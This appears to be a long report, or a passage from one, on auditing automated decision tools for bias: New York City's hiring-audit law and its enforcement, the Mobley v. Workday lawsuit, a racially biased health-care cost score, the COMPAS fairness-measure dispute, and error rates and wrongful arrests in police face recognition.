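The city's résumé-screening example shows how wide this range can be. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The race or sex of another 250 applicants is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 170 / 640, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If they were all Black and the tool had selected them, the ratio would be 1.27.

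On this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. This is an extreme case, because the same missing people cannot belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same racial make-up as the rest, the share dropped to 28%. In the city's example, this assumption adds about 38 Black applicants, and the ratio could still be as low as 0.77 if the tool rejected all of them. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools fail, but a ratio of 0.84 is weak reassurance when many applicants are missing from it. Auditors cannot easily fill the gap, because the city forbids them to infer an applicant's race or sex.

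### Employers who published nothing

Most employers have no published audit. Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as jobseekers and check 391 employers in the months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 of the employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The public cannot tell which of these hundreds of companies were breaking the law and which were not subject to it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Some employers may not use such software. Others may have decided that their recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply. Two employers can use the same model and have different obligations because they describe their decision-making differently.

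Employers also have a reason not to publish their audit results. The researchers put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring one. Employers with good results therefore have more reason to publish than those with bad results. If many act on this, the published audits make hiring software look fairer than it is.

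### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

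Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's sample, including all those with unexplained duplicate figures. They report that the 17 potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The comparison of one problem with 17 therefore leaves out companies that had not published an audit.

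The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations, but complaints rarely reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, three quarters of the calls were misdirected. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Fixing the hotline would help little, because applicants are unlikely to complain about software they do not know an employer has used. Wright and colleagues read the law as not allowing the department to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used it.

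The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, seek technical advice, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the software. It would not investigate why complaints were so rare, set up a way to look for violations without relying on complaints, or commit to a full investigation of the 17 potential problems. It said there was no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited.

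Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, describes the department's larger budget, additional staff and new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in the autumn Levine set out a strategy based on enforcing existing laws. These changes make stricter enforcement of the hiring law more likely, but the law firm's note is a forecast and gives little evidence of what the department has done to employers so far.

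### Are weak audits worse than none?

Some critics think laws like this do harm. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that audits without clear standards give false assurance and can excuse the harms they are supposed to reduce. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, argued in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) that audits treat bias as a technical flaw, give the technology industry more control over how the public judges it, and distract from structural reform.

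The city's audits provide some support for the charge that they give false assurance. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not appear to report how many applicants were in each group. One dashboard based entirely on test data marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when most of the applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers could not find a published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

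But the audits also expose companies to legal risk. More than half contain a ratio below 0.8 that a lawyer could quote in court. If audits reliably protected employers, employers would presumably want to publish them. Few do, which suggests that many think it is safer not to.

The charge that audits displace stronger rules is harder to test because nobody knows what the city would have done without the audit law. Research cited by Gerchick and colleagues found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool and contributed to the omission of age, disability and pregnancy. This shows that companies weakened the audit law, but not that the law displaced a stronger one. The city has also been willing to go further on other uses of algorithms. By November 2026 the City Council had passed a ban on personalised pricing, which uses people's data to charge them different prices.

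Defenders of auditing accept that many audits are poor and want to improve them. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini called for compulsory independent audits against clear standards, with published findings, notice to the people affected, and a form of accreditation for auditors. New York made audits compulsory and required notices, but it left the standards loose and did not accredit anyone. Clear standards and accreditation would probably have prevented several of the failures there. A competent accrediting body would not accept random numbers as evidence about a hiring tool, and a clear standard would specify which group to use as the comparison.

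Better auditors would not help when employers never commission an audit. Reaching those employers would require the city to change who decides whether the law applies, perhaps by making vendors register their tools and customers. Better auditors also could not fill in the race of applicants who never gave it. The critics are right that these audits are poor evidence that a tool is fair, but the city has not tried to improve them, so the record does not show that doing so would be futile.

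### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that use its software repeatedly rejected him. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) summarises his accusation that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him. Like other applicants, Mobley knew when he was rejected, but not whether a program had scored him or how it had scored anyone else.

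The federal laws against discrimination by race, sex, age and disability apply to employers and to their "agents". Mobley argues that Workday became the employers' agent when they gave it the task of rejecting applicants. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California allowed the adverse impact claims to go ahead on that basis, but rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. If Mobley's theory succeeds at trial, the federal laws will cover the vendor, which has no duties under New York's law and is the only party with records from many employers.

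In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective for the age claim. A collective includes only people who choose to join. Preliminary approval means that the court will notify possible members, and it is not a finding of discrimination. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

The latest ruling on the substance of the claims came in June 2026, when the judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*; Morgan, 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*). Workday has its headquarters in California but had argued that the state's civil rights law did not apply. The judge called this position "odd" because it seemed to imply that Workday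 would answer instead to the laws of every state and of countries around the world (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

The state claims matter more now that the federal government has turned against adverse impact cases. In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's suit. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing adverse impact rules a low priority, and the EEOC has since voted to drop the four-fifths rule. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but they can no longer expect the agency's help.

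The EEOC's vote to drop its yearly workforce reports could also affect New York's law. The city's audits use the racial groups listed in those reports, so the city may have to write its own list.

### What court-ordered disclosure can reach

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. An employer in New York can avoid an audit by deciding that the city's law does not cover its software, but Workday has no such choice about records that a court orders it to produce.

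Workday named three disputed features in two filings on 10 November 2026. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two companies built these features with different training data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. The lawsuit covers Fetch, but New York's law probably would not when Fetch suggests people for jobs they have not applied for.

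According to the filings, members of the group described their experiences with 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. Bot Mutiny, which reviewed only Workday's side of the argument, reports the company's claim that outcomes were the same at both kinds of employer, with applicants either rejected or hearing nothing. Workday presents this as evidence that its software was not to blame.

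That inference is weak, because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. A better test would compare the gap between racial groups at employers that have a feature switched on with the gap at employers that don't, or compare the gap at one employer before and after the change. Either comparison would roughly estimate what would have happened without the software. Employers that choose such features may differ from those that don't, so comparing them would need care. New York's required calculations don't include either comparison, since the city's audits cover only people the tool has assessed.

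The data Workday produced in discovery contains no ages, because nobody kept a record of them. The plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age, although the 15,000 people in the collective have joined to claim age discrimination. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. An analyst might estimate ages from graduation dates on résumés, but Workday would certainly contest the estimates. The company already argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the collective. If that is right, the plaintiffs, even with a court order, have the same problem that stops outside researchers in New York, which is not knowing where the software is in use.

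The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of people who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. Workday says the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. It wants the judge to reject them and to break up the age collective too. It argues that recruiters at each employer made the decisions, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. The argument has some force, because the evidence from pymetrics showed that results can differ sharply between jobs. But few rejected applicants could afford to bring such a case alone, and if each had to, most of the evidence would probably never become public.

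Much of what the parties have exchanged may stay confidential, since courts often restrict the use of commercial records in a lawsuit. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. On 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued, the judge is due to hear the plaintiffs' motion to approve the nationwide classes and Workday's motion to break up the age collective.

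## A health-care score and a crime-risk score, judged by different measures

The auditors of hiring tools all used the same basic measure, the impact ratio, because regulators had already chosen it. Two other well-known investigations had no agreed measure. One examined a score that US hospitals used to pick patients for extra care, and the other examined a score that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Each score passed one reasonable test of racial fairness and failed another. Researchers could show which test mattered for the hospital score, but the dispute over the court score has no such clear answer.

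### Choosing patients by their expected cost

Many US hospitals run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs a team of nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The Star Tribune reported in *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) that it was Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sells through its Optum division.

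The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict how much their care will cost the following year. The data include age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and past bills, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

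The programme was for patients with the greatest needs, so cost was a proxy for illness. Sicker people use more care on average, and insurers record every bill, but bills cover only the care that someone received. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every few months and has $10,000 in bills, while the other can't take time off work, misses appointments and has $6,000 in bills. A model that predicts costs accurately will tend to give the second person a lower score, although that person is just as ill and may be in more danger.

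Care for Black patients in the study cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as problems with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the medical system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite an experiment in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to other doctors.

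### Comparing patients with the same score

The team had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, Black and white patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. But at the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

People who see doctors less often may receive fewer diagnoses, so a count of conditions could understate the gap. The team also checked blood tests and blood pressure readings for this reason. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe diabetes. The difference in diabetes alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality, judging by earlier research on blood sugar and death rates.

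The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this. They compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, so a programme of the same size would have taken 2.6 times as many Black patients.

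The simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance, so another of the team's experiments is a better guide to what software could achieve. The researchers trained one new model to predict cost and another to predict how many chronic conditions would flare up, using the same kind of data for both. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7% under the second.

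Doctors did little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

### The tests that the score passed

An auditor who tested only the cost predictions would have approved the score. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059, and the two groups' costs were similar at every other level too. UnitedHealth replied, correctly, that the study had confirmed how well the model predicted cost, which was its purpose. But hospitals were using the predictions to decide who needed help. As long as the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, an accurate prediction of cost will underestimate Black patients' needs.

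The impact ratio would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so the score selected them at roughly 1.6 times the rate for white patients. The score therefore appears to favour Black patients by the standard used in hiring, and it is only after accounting for how ill patients were that we can see it selected too few of them.

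An outsider with black-box access could have calculated those selection rates but could not have seen who was ill. By working with a hospital that used the software, the researchers could link each score to the data used to calculate it, the quantity the model predicted and the patient's later medical records. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

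### What the vendor and regulators did

After the team contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company therefore already had the data it needed to detect the problem.

In an experiment, the researchers and the manufacturer then changed the model to predict a combination of cost and health instead of cost alone. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to develop a corrected product together for a future release, but the paper does not report that any hospital received one. In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the software did not discriminate by race or to stop using it.

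The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a rule in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024), the rule applies to Medicare Advantage plans and to hospitals and doctors who receive federal health funding. It also applies to other health insurers that take federal money. Since 1 May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify "patient care decision support tools" that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. The definition includes paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*.

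Checking a tool's inputs is a poor way to find a biased proxy. A hospital searching for tools that use race would have missed Impact Pro. The rule would have covered the software because it used age and sex, but a hospital that tested only the cost predictions would have found nothing wrong.

It is also unclear how far HHS will enforce these duties. On 13 May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce parts of the rule, and *ACA Section 1557 Rulemaking Notice of Non-enforcement* (Sizemore, 2025) includes the duties on decision tools among those parts. That reading may be too broad, because the announcement mainly concerned gender identity and pregnancy. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports that a June 2026 notice dropped only the gender-identity provisions and left the other prohibitions in force.

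Another change in 2026, to the enforcement of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, may matter more. Title VI forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under which the department no longer uses disparate impact, the health-care counterpart of adverse impact in hiring, to establish this discrimination. Impact Pro did not use race, and the researchers treated its bias as inadvertent, so a complaint about a similar score would have to rest on its effects.

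### COMPAS and the two answers about bias

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that Northpointe, now called equivant, sells to US courts and other criminal justice agencies. The scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Some courts consult the scores when setting bail or sentencing. Northpointe told reporters that the formula included education and employment, but it kept the exact calculation secret, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 investigation that made COMPAS famous.

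The reporters could check the predictions without the formula. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. It treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as high-risk. Both kinds of error, wrong high-risk labels and wrong low-risk labels, disadvantaged Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants high-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low-risk.

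equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that these statistics ignore the groups' different base rates of reoffending. The company argued that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both races. ProPublica's own data support this. Combining its error rates with base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants shows that about 63% of Black defendants with a high-risk label reoffended, as did 59% of white defendants with one.

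*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica's dataset mistakenly included too large a share of reoffenders, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the base rates and the reliability of the labels, but it hardly affects ProPublica's main finding, which concerns false positive rates. These rates count only people who did not reoffend, so including too many reoffenders barely changes them.

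Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the gap was still large at a higher cut-off, which some critics had thought more appropriate. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

### Why the measures conflict

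Chouldechova proved that the two sides' findings were connected. Her proof uses four quantities for each group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk.

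In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high-risk. The other (1 − p)N do not reoffend, and the tool wrongly labels (1 − p)N × FPR of them high-risk. Since PPV is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, the ratio of wrong labels to correct ones must be (1 − PPV)/PPV:

[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

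FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two terms are equal, and any difference in base rates produces a difference in false positive rates. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both groups, and the base rates are 0.5 and 0.4. With 1,200 people in each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 480 |
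| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 390 | 312 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 260 | 208 |
| High-risk labels that are correct (PPV) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, but a person in group A who will not reoffend is about one and a half times as likely to receive it as such a person in the other group. When base rates differ, no adjustment to the tool can make the PPV and both error rates equal across the groups unless its predictions are perfect.

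Developers can choose which quantity to leave unequal. They could lower group A's false positive rate to 29% and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 57% of the group's reoffenders instead of 35%. Chouldechova calculated that the same change to COMPAS would make it miss around 70% of Black defendants who reoffend. Alternatively, developers could give both groups the same error rates and let the PPV differ. If group A had group B's error rates, a high-risk label would be correct for 69% of those labeled in group A and 60% in group B. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best option in some cases. Developers could do this by setting a different cut-off for each race, but two people with the same score could then receive different labels because of their race, which discrimination law sometimes forbids.

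### Choosing and defending a standard

Somebody has to choose the standard for an audit and defend that choice. Northpointe and ProPublica reached opposite verdicts on COMPAS because they chose different standards. More data or more access to the formula would not have resolved their disagreement.

In sentencing, a person can lose their freedom because of a false positive. Chouldechova considers a policy in which everyone labelled high-risk gets a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence length between two groups is then the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added 12 months, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not. This is a strong reason to care about false positive rates, although judges do not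 follow a score so mechanically.

Equal reliability matters too. If a high-risk label meant a 70% chance of reoffending for one race and 50% for another, a judge who treated the labels alike would be misreading them. By Chouldechova's proof, a court that insists on equal reliability has to accept unequal error rates. It should be able to justify them to the people they harm.

When a high-risk label brings help, as it did in the hospital programme, people are harmed when their score is too low. The standard for judging the score was also fairly easy to choose. The programme existed to help people with complex health needs, so patients with equal scores should have been equally ill. UnitedHealth could defend the model as a good predictor of cost, but not cost as a fair measure of illness.

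ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that hired auditors can pick whichever measure their client will pass. The post offers little solid evidence that they do this deliberately, but they have an incentive to. Northpointe defended COMPAS using a measure that the product passed. A published audit using that measure alone would have been accurate but would have left out the gap ProPublica found. An audit report is much more useful if it explains why the auditor chose a measure and gives the results for the main alternatives.

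### Arrests as a proxy for crime

Every measure in the COMPAS dispute depends on knowing who reoffended, but the data show only whom the police arrested. Arrests are therefore a proxy for crime, much as medical bills were a proxy for illness. The New York Civil Liberties Union argues that decades of over-policing in communities of colour will inevitably bias any algorithm based on arrest data (NYCLU). The problem also affects audits. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that a tool can satisfy either side's definition of fairness and still preserve a bias already in the outcome data.

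A simple example shows how badly this can mislead an auditor. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people, in each of which 500 reoffend. A tool treats the groups identically, labelling 300 of the reoffenders and 150 of the others high-risk. Police catch 80% of reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second, whatever their label. An auditor who relies on arrests would see this:

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
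|---|---|---|
| People arrested again | 400 | 250 |
| People labelled high-risk | 450 | 450 |
| High-risk labels followed by an arrest | 53% | 33% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 35% | 40% |

By both measures, the tool seems unfair to the lightly policed group. A developer might respond by labelling fewer people in that group high-risk. The tool would then be harsher on the heavily policed group, whose members behave no worse, and the auditor would record an improvement.

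There are fair arguments against simply abandoning risk scores. Chouldechova notes that statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals do, and that researchers are also investigating racial bias in human decisions. A judge without a score still sees the defendant's arrest record. But these arguments do not fix the fairness measures, and comparisons between tools and judges have the same weakness if they count arrests as crimes.

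Another reply is to count only violent offences, because a victim's report starts many of those cases and police have less discretion over whom to pursue. COMPAS has a separate score for violent reoffending. Using only violent offences probably reduces the bias but cannot remove the uncertainty. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Unsolved crimes distort comparisons between races if police are more likely to catch offenders of one race than another.

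Auditors can also test how much their conclusions depend on the missing information. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend simulating different levels of an unobserved bias, including the worst case. In the Broward County data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the two groups had actually reoffended equally often, police would have had to catch Black reoffenders about 1.3 times as often as white reoffenders to produce those rates. Arrest records alone cannot show whether they did. Obermeyer's team could check hospital bills against blood tests, but auditors of COMPAS have no comparable record of the crimes defendants committed without being caught.

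## Face recognition in policing: error rates and wrongful arrests

Auditors can measure errors in face recognition more reliably than errors in crime-risk scores, because whoever takes the test photographs knows which ones show the same person, while nobody can be sure who really reoffended. In December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published a test of the software that police across the country use to identify suspects. At some settings, the software wrongly matched Black and Asian people far more often than white people. But the test covered only the software's output, and the documented wrongful arrests also depended on what officers did next.

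### How a police search works

An investigator begins with a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person from CCTV, a phone or social media. The software turns the face into a set of numbers and compares it with every photograph in a reference database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software returns the highest-scoring photographs as a list of candidates. Police can also set a minimum score, called a threshold, for inclusion in the list. A trained operator decides whether any candidate is the person in the probe image and passes a likely match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

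British police call this retrospective face recognition, to distinguish it from live systems that scan passers-by. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds roughly 19 million photographs of people in custody.

A search can miss someone who is in the database, or it can return a stranger. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) measures the second error. It counts only searches for people who are not in the database, so every candidate is wrong:

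FPIR = searches that return a candidate above the threshold / all searches for people not in the database

Both error rates depend on the threshold. The figures below come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the full report on the UK test.

| Threshold | Misses per 1,000 searches for people in the database | False matches per 1,000 searches for people not in it |
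|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds 71 more of the people in the database but adds 27 false matches. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds only 8 more and adds 299 false matches.

How far police can trust a candidate list also depends on how often the person they are searching for is in the database. Suppose they run 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.75. If 500 are for people in the database, about 88% of the searches that return any candidates will include the right person. If only 100 are, the figure drops to 46% with the same software.

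### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The reference database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers for each combination of sex and ethnic group. NPL ran 3,513 searches with a photograph of the volunteer in the database and 3,914 without one.

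With no threshold, the right photograph came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The software was therefore very good at finding people who were there. Its false positive rates for people who were not there varied widely:

| Group | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
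| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, nearly all the false matches for Black volunteers involved women, which a breakdown by ethnicity alone would not have shown. False match rates were also higher for people under 42 than for older people.

The white rate at 0.80 is imprecise because its standard error, 0.04%, is as large as the rate itself. One would expect this if every false match came from a single volunteer. With other volunteers, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate, about 140 to 1, might have been very different. But the standard error of the Black rate is only 1.5%, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the two rates.

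At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but how often it found volunteers who were in the database differed by race: 98% for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. As with COMPAS, removing the disparity on one measure left a disparity on another.

False matches harm the people in the database who are wrongly matched, because they may become suspects. Most of these people share the sex and ethnic group of the person in the probe image. NPL estimated who would top the list of wrong candidates if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black people accounted for about 10% of arrests but an estimated 14% of the top wrong candidates with no threshold and 25% with a threshold of 0.70, although the threshold reduced the number of false matches in every group.

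Police searches are harder than the laboratory test, so a low error rate in the laboratory does not guarantee a low one in use. The volunteers' faces were in focus and fully visible, while police often have only a blurred still. The real database is also about 106 times as large, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. If each photograph added an independent chance of a false match, the overall rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁶, or about 19%. The true increase is probably smaller, because some faces are much easier to confuse than others.

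### Earlier tests and their effect on vendors

Researchers had been reporting such gaps for years. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. This suggests that public naming pushed vendors to improve, although the first audit had not tested Amazon or Kairos, so the researchers could not tell whether those two had also improved. That year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms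 that match faces. When the algorithms compared pairs of photographs, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, though a few of the most accurate algorithms for searching databases showed little difference. NIST's tests have since shown large gains in accuracy, with about one error in 1,000 attempts in good conditions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. But the gaps between groups remain. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the face recognition vendor CaraComp, repeats the federation's finding that the top system of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

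### How British police set the threshold

British police chiefs knew that their facial recognition technology was biased more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. In September 2024 the chiefs learned that a National Physical Laboratory review had found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

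Many of the lost leads that forces considered useful may have been wrong. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.90 kept 92% of the correct matches. If real searches behaved the same way, no more than about 15% of them were for people in the database, and over 70% of the searches that returned candidates at the old setting returned only the wrong people. Blurred images probably lower the scores of correct matches too, so police must have lost some real leads. To find out how many, they would have to record whether each candidate turned out to be the right person.

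The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office's summary gives the software a success rate of over 99% at the police setting when the person is in the database. In NPL's results, that rate is 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85, 99.0% at 0.80 and higher below that. Police therefore probably use a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, or none at all. If the threshold is below 0.80, the false positive rates would be higher than the published headline figures.

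The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, first heard of the bias in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police (ICO, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm with no significant demographic variation at suitable settings, and that operational tests would begin early in 2026. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, November 2026) says forces will be able to adopt a new algorithm from 2027. The government also plans to require independent bias testing and to create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. If independent bias testing had been required in 2024, publishing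 the results would have helped little unless someone also had the power to control the threshold.

### From a match to an arrest

By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that involved a mistaken face match. Most of those arrested were Black. One, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail over an assault after police ran a face recognition search on a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police held another, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant.

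The case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, shows how one weak clue can look like several. The *First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed for Williams by the American Civil Liberties Union, describes a grainy probe image, bad lighting and a suspect not facing the camera. After the software suggested Williams, police put an old photograph of him in a line-up of six. They showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the shop's video. She picked Williams, and police used her choice to get an arrest warrant. The police chief at the time later called the detective's work "clearly sloppy".

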